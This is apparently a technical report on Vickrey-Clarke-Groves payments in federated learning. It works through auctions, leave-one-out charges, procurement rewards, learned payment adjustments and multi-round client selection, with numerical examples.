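# VCG payments in federated learning and how to approximate them iteratively

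## Federated learning and the VCG payment rule

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the many phones, hospitals or firms holding it. Each participant uses its own data to work out a correction to the shared model and sends in only the correction. Training depends on participants turning up and computing what the algorithm prescribes, but a participant that bears costs, or that wants the finished model to suit its own data best, may prefer to do something else. The standard economic remedy is Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payments, which three economists developed in papers of 1961, 1971 and 1973. These payments make honest behaviour each participant's best choice by tying its money to the effect of its presence on everyone else. Exact VCG payments are computationally demanding because they require a separate comparison for each participant, between the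 model that everyone trained and the model that the others would have trained without that participant. This is why there is interest in approximating the payments iteratively, through the same kind of exchange that trains the model.

### A training round

Federated learning and its vocabulary come from *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016), which was written with mobile phones in mind. Clients hold the data, and a central server coordinates them. Many later papers call a client an "agent" or "data owner". In discussions of incentives, "client" has to mean both the device and the party behind it, since only that party has interests.

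In the simplest version, a round begins when the server sends the current model, a vector of parameters $w_t$, to the clients. Each client $k$ has a local loss $F_k$, which is the model's average error on that client's own $n_k$ examples. The client computes the gradient $g_k = \nabla F_k(w_t)$, the direction in which a change of parameters would raise this loss fastest, and returns it. The server then moves the model a small step the opposite way:

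$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_k p_k\, g_k .$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $p_k$ is the weight of client $k$, with all the weights adding up to one. McMahan and colleagues weight clients by their share of the data, so that a client with 300 of 1,000 examples has a weight of 0.3, though a federation could also weight everyone equally. The weighted sum of gradients is exactly the gradient of the global loss

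$$F(w) = \sum_k p_k F_k(w),$$

so the server takes the same step that it would take with all the data in one place.

Federated averaging, the algorithm that made the method practical, lets each client take many such steps on its own before returning its model to the server, which averages the returned models with the same weights. In the experiments of 2016, this cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with the one-step version. Fewer rounds mattered because communication was the bottleneck. Phones upload slowly, and their owners let them take part only when plugged in and on an unmetered connection. For the same reason, the server picks a random fraction of the clients in each round.

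In an ordinary round, the server sees only the gradients of the clients' losses at the current model, not their examples or loss values. These updates can still reveal a lot. If the model's inputs are word counts, for instance, the non-zero entries of a client's gradient show exactly which words its owner has typed. McMahan and colleagues point out that clients could send their updates anonymously, since averaging doesn't require the sender's identity. Payments rule this out because somebody has to know whom to bill. The server also can't tell from a gradient alone whether it was computed honestly from real data. The 2016 paper mentions clients that never respond or that send corrupted updates, but does not address these problems.

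### Two reasons for money to change hands

*Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (Procaccia, Shao and Shapira, 2025) lists the costs of taking part as computing, bandwidth, the labour of curating data and the risk to privacy. The client alone bears these costs, while everyone benefits from the trained model. In the paper's example, two clients each see mostly one type of case and only rarely the type that is common for the other, but both need a model that handles both types. If each contributes one labelled example, the pair will probably cover both types. If one contributes nothing, the other has to keep labelling until a rare case turns up, which takes about fifty examples when rare cases are 2 per cent of its data. This lopsided arrangement is nevertheless stable, because neither client can lower its own cost by changing its contribution alone. *Incentive-Based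 Federated Learning*, a survey by Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya (2025), describes free riders that only pretend to work by sending back the model they have just received, sometimes with a little noise added as a disguise. The natural remedy for such costs is for the server to pay the clients.

The other reason is that clients' data differ, so the model that is best for the federation is seldom the best for any one member, and a client can pull the result its way by exaggerating its updates. Chen and Wang (2026), in *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents*, work this out for a simple task in which $N$ clients jointly estimate an average. If one client multiplies every gradient by $a > 1$, its own squared error after long training is multiplied by $\left(\frac{N}{a+N-1}\right)^2$. With ten clients and tripled gradients, that client's error falls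 by about 31 per cent, while the federation's average squared error rises by one thirty-sixth of the squared distance between that client's own mean and the common one. (Their clients exchange models with neighbours and have no server, but the effect on the average is the same.) To correct this, the payment goes the other way, and the server charges each client for the loss that its influence imposes on the rest.

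A hospital might have both motives at once, but researchers have mostly studied them separately. Zhang, Wei and Berry (2021), in *Faithful Edge Federated Learning*, set costs aside and study clients that disagree about the model. Procaccia and colleagues include costs but treat the cost of each example as public knowledge, so clients can lie only about what their data look like.

The letter $p$ stands for money received in some papers and money paid in others, so this report uses a separate term for each case. A *VCG reward* is a payment from the server to a client that supplies data or effort at a cost. A *VCG charge* is a payment from a client to the server for the loss that the client's presence imposes on the others. Both are written as positive amounts, so a charge of $x$ is equivalent to a reward of $-x$.

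### What the payments should achieve

The theory needs an assumption about how clients weigh money against outcomes. The usual one is *quasi-linear utility*: a client's utility is the value it places on the outcome, in money, plus whatever it receives. In terms of losses, a client that ends up with model $w$ and pays the charge $P_k$ has the overall loss

$$J_k = F_k(w) + P_k ,$$

and tries to make it small. The formula looks innocent, but it implies that one unit of prediction error is worth a fixed sum, however rich or poor the client is and however good the model has already become. Somebody has to put a price on a percentage point of accuracy before the rule can start.

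A mechanism, meaning a rule that turns reports into an outcome and payments, is *truthful* if no client gains by misreporting, whatever the others report. That is a demanding standard, since a client need not form any opinion about how its fellows will behave. *Faithful* describes a mechanism in which no client gains by departing from any step of the algorithm if the others follow it. The second notion asks for more in one respect and less in another. It covers the client's computing and message-passing as well as its reports, but it promises nothing to a client whose neighbours are misbehaving. Petcu, Faltings and Parkes (2008), in *M-DPOP*, explain why something has to give. When the participants themselves carry out the calculations behind the payments, each one's incentives depend on the others having calculated correctly, a weakening which earlier work had labelled the "cost of decentralization".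 Federated learning is in exactly this position. The server does the adding up, but every number it adds comes from a client. (Some papers, Zhang and colleagues among them, use the two words interchangeably.)

*Voluntary participation* means that no client is worse off for joining. *Budget balance* has a weak form, in which the server need not add money, and a strict form, in which payments sum to zero because all the money some clients pay goes to other clients.

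### The rule in a three-bid auction

*Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, a textbook chapter by Nisan, proves the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. If at least three outcomes are possible and participants may rank them in any order, then the only rule without payments that nobody can manipulate is dictatorship by one participant. Payments make other rules possible, but only some payments prevent manipulation. Suppose a seller gives a single item to whoever claims to value it most. If the item is free, everyone exaggerates, and if the winner pays its own bid, everyone bids less than the item is worth to them and tries to guess what the others will offer.

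William Vickrey's solution was to let the highest bidder win and pay the second-highest bid. Nisan and Ronen (2011), in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, give an example in which Alice values an item at 2 million dollars, Bob at 1.7 million and Carol at 1 million. If all three bid honestly, Alice wins, pays 1.7 million and is 0.3 million better off. Any other bid above Bob's would not change her price, and a bid below his would lose her the item and the gain. Bob or Carol could win only by bidding more than 2 million, and would then pay 2 million for an item worth 1.7 million to Bob and 1 million to Carol.

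Alice's price also equals the harm her presence does to the others, and the general rule is built on this interpretation. Without her, Bob would have received the item, which he values at 1.7 million, but with her there, he and Carol get nothing. The others therefore lose 1.7 million in total. Bob and Carol pay nothing because their presence doesn't change the outcome for anyone else.

The same auction can be run in reverse to set a reward. Suppose a server needs an update from one client, and three clients state costs of 3, 5 and 8. The server picks the client with the lowest cost and pays it 5, the second-lowest cost. Such reverse auctions are the most common type in federated learning, according to Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya.

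### Groves payments and why honesty is optimal

Now let the outcome be a model instead of the winner of an item. Each client reports a loss function $\hat F_k$, which may or may not be its true $F_k$, and the server chooses the model $\hat w$ that minimises the weighted sum of the reported losses. A *Groves payment* charges client $k$

$$P_k = \frac{1}{p_k}\Big[\sum_{j\neq k} p_j \hat F_j(\hat w) - h_k\Big],$$

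where $h_k$ is any quantity that does not depend on what client $k$ reports. The first term is the loss of all the others under the chosen model. Dividing by $p_k$ converts the amount from the scale of the global loss to the scale of the client's own.

The proof of truthfulness takes little more than adding the charge to the client's true loss:

$$J_k = F_k(\hat w) + P_k = \frac{1}{p_k}\Big[\,p_k F_k(\hat w) + \sum_{j\neq k} p_j \hat F_j(\hat w) - h_k\Big].$$

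Client $k$ cannot influence $h_k$, so it wants the model that minimises the remaining terms in the brackets. These are the total weighted loss, computed from the client's true loss and everyone else's reported losses. If the client reports $\hat F_k = F_k$, the server minimises this same total. If it reports anything else, the server minimises a different total, and the result can only be equal or worse for the client. This holds whether or not the other reports are honest, so truthful reporting is a dominant strategy. Nisan and Ronen make the same argument in terms of gains, where the payment makes a participant's utility equal to total welfare plus a term it cannot influence. *A System for Distributed Mechanisms (2007)* calls the general result Groves's theorem, which covers every choice of $h_k$.

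The proof assumes that each client's loss depends only on its own data and the chosen model, and that the server finds the best model for the reports. The auction shows why the second assumption matters. If a faulty algorithm gave the item to the second-highest bidder at the third-highest price, Bob would win and pay 1 million. Alice would then gain by bidding below Bob, and Bob would respond by bidding below her. Neither would have a bid that is best whatever the other does, even though the payment formula is unchanged. Gradient training stops near the best model rather than at it, so the theorem does not automatically apply to an approximate scheme.

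In federated learning, clients send gradients rather than whole functions. Zhang and colleagues show that when one client multiplies its gradients by a constant $\gamma$, training moves toward the model that is optimal when that client's loss is counted $\gamma$ times. Sending the scaled gradients therefore amounts to reporting the function $\gamma F_k$, and the proof covers this misreport as it does any other.

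### Choosing the free term

The free term $h_k$ does not affect incentives, but it determines who ends up with the money. Setting it to zero can make the payments far larger than the federation's benefit. In the model of Procaccia and colleagues, reaching the accuracy target is worth one unit to each client. If ten clients reach it at a cost of 0.2 each, a Groves payment with no free term gives each client the combined utility of the other nine, which is 7.2 units, so the server pays 72 units in total to support a federation whose members gain 8.

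The VCG rule is the Groves payment in which $h_k$ is the smallest loss that the others could have reached on their own. With honest reports, write $w^o$ for the model that minimises the global loss and $w^o_{-k}$ for the *leave-one-out model*, the one that would be best if client $k$ were absent. The charge is then

$$P_k^{\mathrm{VCG}} = \frac{1}{p_k}\Big[\sum_{j\neq k} p_j F_j(w^o) - \sum_{j\neq k} p_j F_j(w^o_{-k})\Big].$$

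This is calculated in the same way as Alice's price, but with losses in place of bids. It equals the other clients' losses with the client present minus the losses they would have had without it.

The charge is never negative, because no model serves the others better than the one chosen for them alone. Charges therefore satisfy weak budget balance. Voluntary participation follows almost as quickly. Putting the charge into $J_k$ gives

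$$J_k = \frac{1}{p_k}\Big[F(w^o) - \sum_{j\neq k} p_j F_j(w^o_{-k})\Big] \le F_k(w^o_{-k}),$$

since $F(w^o)$ cannot exceed $F(w^o_{-k})$. The client does at least as well as it would by staying away and using the model that the others trained. That is a particular idea of what staying away involves. A client that trains alone will always fit its own training examples at least as well as any shared model does, and it pays nobody. If it has plenty of data, the inequality gives it no reason to join. Its reason would have to come from better predictions on new cases, which training losses do not measure.

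VCG payments cannot, in general, be strictly balanced. VCG charges leave the server with a surplus, which Petcu and colleagues found reached as much as 35 per cent of the total utility in some of their scheduling and allocation problems. Refunding it in any obvious way would distort the incentives, because a client's refund would then depend on its own report. With VCG rewards, the server has to fund the payments, and it can do so comfortably only if the model is worth more to it than the rewards cost. Chen and Wang count the lack of balance and the need for a server to collect the payments among the main practical objections to VCG.

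One reason to accept these defects is a theorem Kevin Roberts proved in 1979: Groves payments and their weighted versions are the only non-trivial truthful mechanisms when participants may have any preferences over three or more outcomes. Losses in machine learning give rise to a narrower class of preferences, so the theorem does not rule out another truthful mechanism for federated learning. It does suggest that such a mechanism would have to exploit some special feature of the problem.

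### Why the exact rule needs every absence

Ordinary training produces only one of the two kinds of model in the VCG formula, $w^o$. An example from Petcu and colleagues shows why the other kind is unavoidable. Three participants must agree on a set of joint decisions, and the best overall choice gives them values of 6, 6 and 3.

| Participant removed | Others' value in their own best outcome | Others' value in the outcome chosen for all | Charge |
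|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 + 6 = 11 | 6 + 3 = 9 | 2 |
| Second | 7 + 4 = 11 | 6 + 3 = 9 | 2 |
| Third | 6 + 6 = 12 | 6 + 6 = 12 | 0 |

The right-hand totals can be read off the chosen outcome, but finding the numbers 11, 11 and 12 requires solving the problem again with each participant removed in turn. The payments are also hard to guess. The first participant's presence raises the second's value from 5 to 6 but lowers the third's from 6 to 3, so it owes the net loss of 2. The third participant gets the least value and owes nothing.

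Three participants thus require four optimisations. *A Faithful Distributed Implementation of Dual Decomposition and Average Consensus Algorithms (2013)* writes the rule for costs instead of values, but whoever sets the charges must still minimise the cost of the whole society and then of each society with one member missing. Spreading the work over a network does not reduce the number of optimisations. The distributed version of VCG in *A Truthful Mechanism Design for Distributed Optimisation Algorithms in Networks (2025)* replaces the central calculation with $N+1$ distributed ones for $N$ participants.

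In federated learning, each of these optimisations is a training run, so the payments require one additional run per client. A client must not take part in the run that excludes it, since it would otherwise pull the leave-one-out model towards $w^o$ and make its influence on the others look small. Even with all the models, the server would lack the losses $F_j(w^o)$ and $F_j(w^o_{-k})$ that the formula compares, because clients send only gradients in an ordinary round.

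## Setting rewards for clients who supply data at a cost

A hospital that must clean and label its records before training on them will want the server to cover the expense, and probably to pay something extra. In the reverse auction above, the server needed an update from only one client. It usually needs data from several, and the value of one client's data then depends on whose data the server already has.

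### Choosing the data and paying for it

The server begins by asking every client how much data it can supply and at what cost. It then decides how much of each offer to accept, looking for the combination with the greatest *welfare*, meaning the value of the resulting model minus the reported cost of the accepted data. The clients contribute what the server has accepted, and client $k$ receives

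$$R_k = S^* - S^*_{-k} + \hat c_k .$$

Here $S^*$ is the greatest welfare attainable with all clients' offers, $S^*_{-k}$ is the greatest attainable without client $k$, and $\hat c_k$ is the cost client $k$ reported for its accepted data. Client $k$ receives this reported cost plus the full amount by which its presence raises welfare.

Inflating a reported cost does not by itself raise a client's reward. The payment refunds the reported cost $\hat c_k$, but $S^*$ already has $\hat c_k$ subtracted from it, so the two cancel. As with any Groves payment, a client's report can change its reward only by changing the outcome, which here means the data that the server accepts.

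Suppose clients A, B and C report costs of 10, 15 and 20, and the server has a value for the model trained on each combination of their data.

| Data accepted from | Value of the model | Total cost | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| B | 45 | 15 | 30 |
| C | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| A and B | 70 | 25 | 45 |
| A and C | 62 | 30 | 32 |
| B and C | 72 | 35 | 37 |
| A, B and C | 84 | 45 | 39 |

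The server takes data from A and B but not C, because adding C would raise the model's value by 14 at a cost of 20. Without A, the best choice would be B and C, with a welfare of 37, so A receives 45 − 37 + 10 = 18. Without B, it would be A and C, with a welfare of 32, so B receives 45 − 32 + 15 = 28. C receives nothing because its absence would not change the outcome. The rewards total 46, so the server keeps 24 of the model's value of 70.

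Each reward is also the highest cost the client could have claimed and still been chosen. If A claimed a cost of 17, the server would still choose A and B, and A would still receive 18. If A claimed 19, the server would choose B and C instead, and A would lose its profit of 8. C could be chosen by claiming a cost below 14, but it would then receive 14 for data that costs it 20.

The same reasoning applies to the amount of data a client offers. An honest client's profit is $S^* - S^*_{-k}$, and a larger offer can only widen the server's choice, so withholding data never increases the client's profit. Overstating the amount is more of a problem, because the server might accept data that doesn't exist. *Optimal Procurement Auction for Cooperative Production of Virtual Products* (Cong, Weng and colleagues, 2020), which named this kind of auction Procurement-VCG, imposes a heavy penalty on any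 client that fails to deliver what the server has accepted. The paper doesn't address how the server would measure the quality of the delivered data, so the penalty does little to deter a client from delivering worthless records in the promised quantity.

The numbers in the table's second column are the hardest to obtain, because the server needs them before it has trained anything. For banks that jointly train a model of credit risk, Cong and colleagues suggest multiplying the expected fall in the bad-debt rate by the sum lent, but this still requires a forecast of how good each possible model would be. The number of client combinations also grows quickly, from seven with three clients to more than a billion with thirty. This is one reason many auctions pick clients greedily and pay threshold prices instead.

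### When the rewards exceed the value of the model

In the example, the server pays less than the model is worth because the clients can partly replace one another. If C is absent, and A's data and B's data are worth nothing separately but still 70 together, the best welfare is still 45. Without either one, welfare falls to zero, so A receives 45 + 10 = 55 and B receives 45 + 15 = 60, and the server pays a total of 115 for a model worth 70.

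Both clients collect the entire welfare, because either could destroy it by leaving. With $n$ indispensable clients, the shortfall is $n-1$ times the welfare, so it gets worse as the federation grows. (The rewards would also reward collusion: if A and B agreed to report costs of zero, each would receive 70.)

A minimum standard, like the accuracy target of Procaccia and colleagues, is enough to make data sets useful only in combination. If a hospital won't use a diagnostic model below a certain accuracy, and losing any one member would leave the federation's model just short of it, then every member is indispensable.

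The budget is safe under *diminishing returns*, when a client's data adds less value the more data the others contribute. The argument has two steps. If client $k$ left, the server could at least carry on with the data it had accepted from the others. The reward therefore cannot exceed the value that client $k$ adds to the group already chosen:

$$R_k \le V(\text{chosen group}) - V(\text{chosen group without } k).$$

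For A this limit is 70 − 45 = 25, and for B it is 70 − 40 = 30. If the chosen clients join one at a time, diminishing returns mean that each adds at least as much value on arrival as its limit, which is what it would add by arriving last. The limits, and therefore the rewards, sum to no more than the value of the model. In the example, the limits sum to 55, which is below 70. When A and B are both indispensable, each limit is 70 and the argument fails.

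In their 2020 paper, Cong and colleagues assumed both diminishing returns and super-additivity, which means that clients create at least as much value together as they do separately. These assumptions are nearly incompatible. If having no data is worth nothing, diminishing returns imply that clients together create *at most* the sum of their separate values. Both conditions can hold only if the total equals that sum, which rules out the synergy that super-additivity was supposed to describe.

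Their more general theorem is more useful, because it shows how a server can sometimes afford indispensable clients after all. Suppose the server knows the range in which each client's cost and capacity must lie. It can then use the free term of the Groves payment to reduce the rewards, as long as even the least promising version of each client, with the highest possible cost and the least data, would still be willing to join. A client's profit shrinks to the difference in welfare between its actual self and that worst version. Such a scheme can satisfy both voluntary participation and weak budget balance if and only if

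$$\sum_k \big[S^* - S^*(k \text{ at its worst})\big] \le S^*$$

for every combination of costs and capacities that the server considers possible.

Suppose again that A and B are both indispensable, and that the server knows A's cost is at most 12 and B's at most 18. If A's cost were 12, welfare would fall from 45 to 43, so A's profit is 2 and its reward is 12. By the same calculation, B's profit is 3 and its reward is 18. The server now pays 30 in total and keeps 40. If it knew only that neither cost exceeds 40, it would have to pay each client 40, and would again spend more than the model is worth. Knowing upper limits on the clients' costs can therefore take the place of competition, provided the limits are correct. If A's cost were 13, the reward of 12 would not cover it, so A would not take part and the model could not be trained.

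### Fair-VCG and its learned adjustments

Having many interchangeable clients raises the opposite question of what to do with the surplus. *A VCG-based Fair Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning* (Cong, Yu and colleagues, 2020) considers federations of companies that struggle to agree on how to divide the profit. Its Fair-VCG mechanism returns part of the surplus to the clients so that the price per unit of data is as equal as possible.

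Each client reports the quality of its data, a single number that also reflects quantity, and a cost type that determines how expensive the data is to supply. The server computes an *acceptance vector*, which gives the fraction of each client's data, from zero to one, that it will use. It then pays the VCG reward $R_k$ and adds two adjustments:

$$\text{payment to } k = R_k + h(\text{reports of the others}) + g(\text{quality reported by } k).$$

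The first adjustment is an ordinary free term, but the second is not, because it depends on the client's own report. Cong and colleagues make $g$ an increasing function, so no client gains by understating its quality, and they assume that no client can report more quality than it has. Without that assumption, a client whose data is too expensive for the server to accept could exploit the second term by exaggerating how much data it has. It would collect a slightly higher payment and never have to deliver anything.

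The adjustments have to work for every possible set of reports. In general, no formula gives the best $h$ and $g$, so the server trains neural networks to represent them. The training loss penalises unequal prices per unit of quality (weight 0.4), payments that leave a client worse off for joining (0.3) and total payments above the federation's revenue (0.3). The network for $g$ has no negative weights, so its output can only rise with quality. Training requires no client data. In each iteration, the server draws 100 hypothetical federations at random from its beliefs about qualities and costs, computes the exact VCG rewards for each, and adjusts the networks to reduce the loss.

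The 2020 experiments simulated only the payments and did not train a federated model. Ten clients had qualities between 0 and 5 and unit costs between 0 and 1, and revenue was proportional to the square root of the total accepted quality. The networks converged after about 120 iterations. By then the procedure had solved about 132,000 welfare problems, because each of the 100 federations in every iteration needs one solution with all ten clients and ten more, each leaving out a different client. Solving that many is easy when revenue follows a known formula and a sorting routine finds the best choice, but it would be infeasible if each solution required training a model.

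In one test, every client had one unit of quality, and unit costs rose from 0.1 to 1.0. The server accepted the six cheapest clients and paid each of them a VCG reward of 0.67 and an adjustment of 0.34. It also paid the adjustment to each of the four rejected clients, just for taking part. The server spent 4.0 of its revenue of about 7.7 on VCG rewards and 3.4 on adjustments, which left it with about 0.3.

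The learned adjustments can also push the server into deficit. When all ten clients had a unit cost of 0.8, revenue was 6.25, the VCG rewards were 3.13 and the adjustments added 3.53, leaving the server 0.40 short. Without the adjustments, it would have kept half the revenue. Cong and colleagues put the probability of such uniformly high costs below 1 per cent. Still, the argument from diminishing returns rules out deficits, while a penalty in a training loss only discourages them.

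Whether Fair-VCG divides money better than other sharing rules remained an open question for some time. The survey *Incentive Mechanisms for Federated Learning* (2021) recommended comparing Fair-VCG and Procurement-VCG with rules such as the Shapley value, which pays each client its average contribution over all the orders in which the clients could join. *Intelligent Agents for Auction-based Federated Learning* (2024) still called for the same comparison, and for more efficient ways to compute the payments as the number of clients grows.

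### Learning costs by asking: the 2024 revision

In June 2024, Cong, Yu and colleagues replaced the Fair-VCG paper with a revision that kept the title but changed most of the content. The mechanism, now called Procurement-VCG, drops the fairness objective, the function $g$ and the neural networks, and pays the plain VCG reward $R_k$. It penalizes clients for undelivered data instead of assuming that they cannot overclaim. The proof of weak budget balance relies on diminishing returns but not on super-additivity.

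In the revision's simulation, the price per unit was nearly the same for all ten clients, although the rule, unlike the one in the 2020 version, isn't designed to equalize prices. Cong and colleagues explain that each client's reward depends on the reports of all the others, and that any single client has less influence when there are many.

The larger change concerns how the server finds out what data costs. A cost type is convenient only if the server already knows the shape of the cost curve, which the 2020 version proposed to estimate from market surveys. In the revision, clients report *marginal* costs, meaning the cost of supplying one more unit, at amounts that the server names. After a first set of questions spread over each client's full capacity, the server repeats three steps:

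1. **Report.** The server proposes an amount of data for each client, and the client states its marginal cost at that amount and at fractions of it. The server also measures how much its own revenue would rise with a little more data from each client.
2. **Interpolation.** It fits smooth curves to all the answers so far, one for each client's marginal cost and one for marginal revenue.
3. **Maximisation.** It raises a client's amount if the marginal revenue exceeds the marginal cost and lowers it in the opposite case, without going below zero or above the reported capacity. It also calculates the best amounts according to the fitted curves. When these agree with the actual proposals, the process stops.

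This is gradient ascent on welfare, much as training is gradient descent on loss, and it yields $S^*$. The rewards also need $S^*_{-k}$ for every client. Repeating the whole exchange with each client missing would multiply the number of reports by roughly the number of clients. The server avoids this by finding the best amounts without client $k$ on the curves it has already fitted, and asks no further questions. If $x^*$ are the amounts chosen with everyone present and $z$ the amounts chosen without client $k$, the reward is

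$$R_k = \big[r(x^*) - r(z)\big] + \sum_{j \neq k} \big[c_j(z_j) - c_j(x^*_j)\big],$$

where $r$ is revenue and $c_j$ is the cost to client $j$. The first part is the revenue that the server would lose without the client, and the second is the extra cost that the others would bear in replacing its data. In the three-client example, removing A would *raise* the value of the model by 2, from 70 to 72, but would add 20 to the others' costs, which again gives 18. The server obtains each difference as an area under a fitted curve.

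How far this can go wrong depends mainly on the revenue curve. With ten clients, revenue is a function of ten amounts, far too many to map from a few dozen measurements. Cong and colleagues therefore assume that revenue depends only on a weighted total of the data, $r(x) = \phi(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n)$, with a fixed weight for each client. A unit from one client is then always worth the same number of units from another, whoever else takes part. This assumption fails when clients have different kinds of data, and it fails even in the three-client example. Under it, A and C would have to add the same amount to B's data, because each is worth 40 alone, but A and B together are worth 70 while B and C are worth 72. The discrepancy is small here, but it could be large for a client that holds the only examples of a rare disease.

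The revision does include a theorem about fitted curves. Honesty remains the best strategy if three conditions hold:

- The fitted curves lead to the same best amounts as the true ones.
- They agree with the true curves at those amounts.
- The fitted cost curves lie below the true cost curves everywhere else.

For the last condition, Cong and colleagues point out that regression on noisy data tends to flatten slopes, which would lower the fitted costs, but this isn't guaranteed for any given client. The first condition holds only approximately when the process stops, and the theorem does not bound how much a client could gain from a small mismatch.

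The test was again a simulated economy. Ten clients had capacities from 1 to 10 and costs that grew with the square of the amount supplied, and both costs and revenue came with 10 per cent noise. After 50 repetitions, which was also the maximum allowed, the proposed amounts had settled near the exact optimum. The payments followed the exact ones closely in the published charts, but the paper gives no figure for the payment error. (Anyone who wants to reproduce the benchmark should know that its formula for the best amount has a misprint. A client should supply the *smaller* of its unconstrained optimum and its capacity, where the paper prints the larger.)

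The companion paper and the revision also assume that the server collects the full value of the model from its users. For this, Cong and colleagues rely on a mechanism by the economists Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean, which uses correlations between buyers' valuations to charge each buyer the full amount the product is worth to it. Few sellers manage this. If the server in the three-client example paid the same rewards but collected only 60 per cent of the model's value, it would take in 42 and owe 46. Li, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Performance-Based Pricing for Federated Learning via Auction*, study the selling side more directly, with truthful auctions that price a federated model by its performance. They also analyse how welfare and profit change when the model performs better or worse in use than in the test that set the price.

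### Rewards over many rounds

So far, the server has bought all the data at once, but clients come and go over the many rounds of training. If the server held a separate VCG auction in every round, the mechanism would no longer be truthful.

Take the reverse auction with costs of 3, 5 and 8 again, and suppose the server needs one update in each of two rounds and each client has enough battery for only one update. If everyone is honest, the cheapest client wins the first round, receives 5 and makes a profit of 2. The second-cheapest then wins the second round and receives 8. But the cheapest client can do better by asking for 6 in the first round. It loses that round to the client with a cost of 5, so its only competitor in the second round is the client with a cost of 8, and it receives 8 for a profit of 5.

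A single VCG calculation for both rounds removes the incentive to bid dishonestly. The server accepts the two cheapest clients and pays each of them 8, the cost of the third client, who would have replaced either one. The cheapest client makes its profit of 5 by bidding honestly. The server pays 16 in total, compared with 13 in two separate auctions with honest bids, but clients who anticipated the second auction would both have demanded about 8 anyway.

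The joint calculation requires the server to know before the first round which clients will be available later. In federated learning, the server must also know how an update in one round affects the value of updates in the next. In *Sustainable Federated Learning with Long-term Online VCG Auction Mechanism*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2022) identify these links between rounds as one of two obstacles to using VCG directly. The other is that VCG requires the best possible selection of clients. No formula exists for that selection because the server cannot see the clients' data and doesn't know in advance how the model will respond to them.

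The proposed method uses deep reinforcement learning to train a neural network to select clients, aiming to maximise welfare over the whole of training. This changes guarantees such as voluntary participation, which now applies to training as a whole rather than to each round. A client that leaves halfway may well have incurred more in costs than it has been paid.

The leave-one-out problem takes a new form here, because the server needs to know how well the *best selection policy* would have done without each client. Computing this directly would mean training another network from scratch for every client. An auction with one client missing is very similar to the full auction, so Wu and colleagues let the networks share what they have learned. *Cooperation & Competition* (Wu, 2024), a doctoral thesis, does this by transferring network parameters. This halved training time, but the number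 of networks still grows with the number of clients.

In experiments on several real data sets, the mechanism achieved 36 per cent more long-term welfare than the best earlier methods and paid out 37 per cent less. The gain in welfare shows that planning across rounds is worthwhile, but not that clients would report honestly. Reinforcement learning generally finds a good selection rather than the best one, so a client that knew where the learned policy falls short might profit from a false report, as Alice could under the faulty auction algorithm. Wu, Guo and colleagues later studied the case in which the set of clients changes periodically, in *Long-Term Adaptive VCG Auction Mechanism for Sustainable Federated Learning* (2024).

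More recent auctions still optimise for the long term, but also try to ensure that clients deliver what they promise. *Long-Term Client Selection for Federated Learning with Non-IID Data* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a truthful auction for connected vehicles, which have limited computing power and unreliable connections. The usual way to judge the vehicles' data is to let all of them train in each round and then discard the less useful results, which wastes the energy used to produce them. The auction selects vehicles by long-term data quality and energy cost to maximise welfare, and requires a deposit from those that take part. The deposit fills a gap in Procurement-VCG, which penalises clients for undelivered data but relies on the server being able to collect the penalty after a client has left.

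In *FedCross* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the sellers are base stations rather than devices. Users move between regions during training, and the server runs a procurement auction among the stations that serve them, giving the best rewards to stations that deliver high-quality models. This reduces the number of bidders, so an exact VCG rule would require computing fewer outcomes with one bidder removed, but each station's bid has to reflect the costs of all the users it serves.

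## Setting charges for clients who want the model to fit their own data

Suppose a children's hospital trains a diagnostic model with nine general hospitals. Its records are already clean and labelled, so it has no costs to recover, but it objects to a shared model that will fit adults better than children. The hospital can leave and train alone, or stay and pull the model towards its own patients by exaggerating its gradients. A VCG charge makes exaggeration unprofitable. It also leaves the hospital a reason to stay, provided the federation as a whole is better off with the hospital in it.

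The conflict disappears if all data are interchangeable, because each client then cares only about how much data the federation has, and all clients want the same model. According to Procaccia and colleagues, some earlier models of incentives assume that data are interchangeable.

### Joining or training alone

A client that joins gets a model trained on more data, but some of that data describes other people's cases. Donahue and Kleinberg (2020), in *Model-sharing Games*, calculate this trade-off exactly for clients that each want to estimate the mean of their own data. Let $s^2$ be the average variance of the samples within a client, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the true means across clients. Client $k$ has $n_k$ of the federation's $n$ samples. Its expected squared error is $s^2/n_k$ if it works alone. If it joins and everyone uses the average of all the samples, its error is

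$$\frac{s^2}{n} + \sigma^2\,\frac{(n-n_k)^2+\sum_{j\neq k} n_j^2}{n^2}.$$

The first term is the sampling error, which shrinks as the federation grows. The second is the error added by averaging with clients whose true means are different.

When all clients have the same number of samples, they do best together if each has fewer than $s^2/\sigma^2$ samples and best alone if each has more. Donahue and Kleinberg take $s^2=10$ and $\sigma^2=1$, so the threshold is 10. Three clients with 5 samples each reduce their error from 2 to 1.3 by federating, while three clients with 25 samples each would double theirs, from 0.4 to 0.8. If two clients have 5 samples and the third has 25, the large client's error is 0.40 alone and 0.41 in the federation, so it leaves. The small clients also have lower error without it, 1.5 as a pair compared with 1.55 when the large client is included.

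These figures are averages over all the true means a client might have, so they don't help a client that already suspects it is unusual. Zhang and colleagues cover this case with *risk bounds*. Each bound is an upper limit, valid with probability $1-\delta$, on how much worse a model does on a client's new cases than the best possible model for that client. Let $E_k$ be client $k$'s expected loss on new cases, $P_k$ the distribution of its data and $w_k^L$ the model it trains alone. The bound for leaving is

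$$E_k(w_k^L)-\min_w E_k(w)\;\le\;\frac{C}{n_k},$$

and the bound for joining is

$$E_k(w^o)-\min_w E_k(w)\;\le\; C\sum_j \frac{p_j^2}{n_j}+2\,\Big\|P_k-\sum_j p_jP_j\Big\| .$$

The constant is $C = L_\ell^2\, d\log(2d/\delta)/(4\mu)$, where $d$ is the number of parameters, $L_\ell$ is the largest gradient norm of any single example's loss at $w^o$, and $\mu$ is the minimum curvature of the loss. If clients' weights match their shares of the data, the first term of the joining bound is $C/n$. The second term measures how far the client's data are from the federation's overall mix, and collecting more data of the same kinds does not reduce it.

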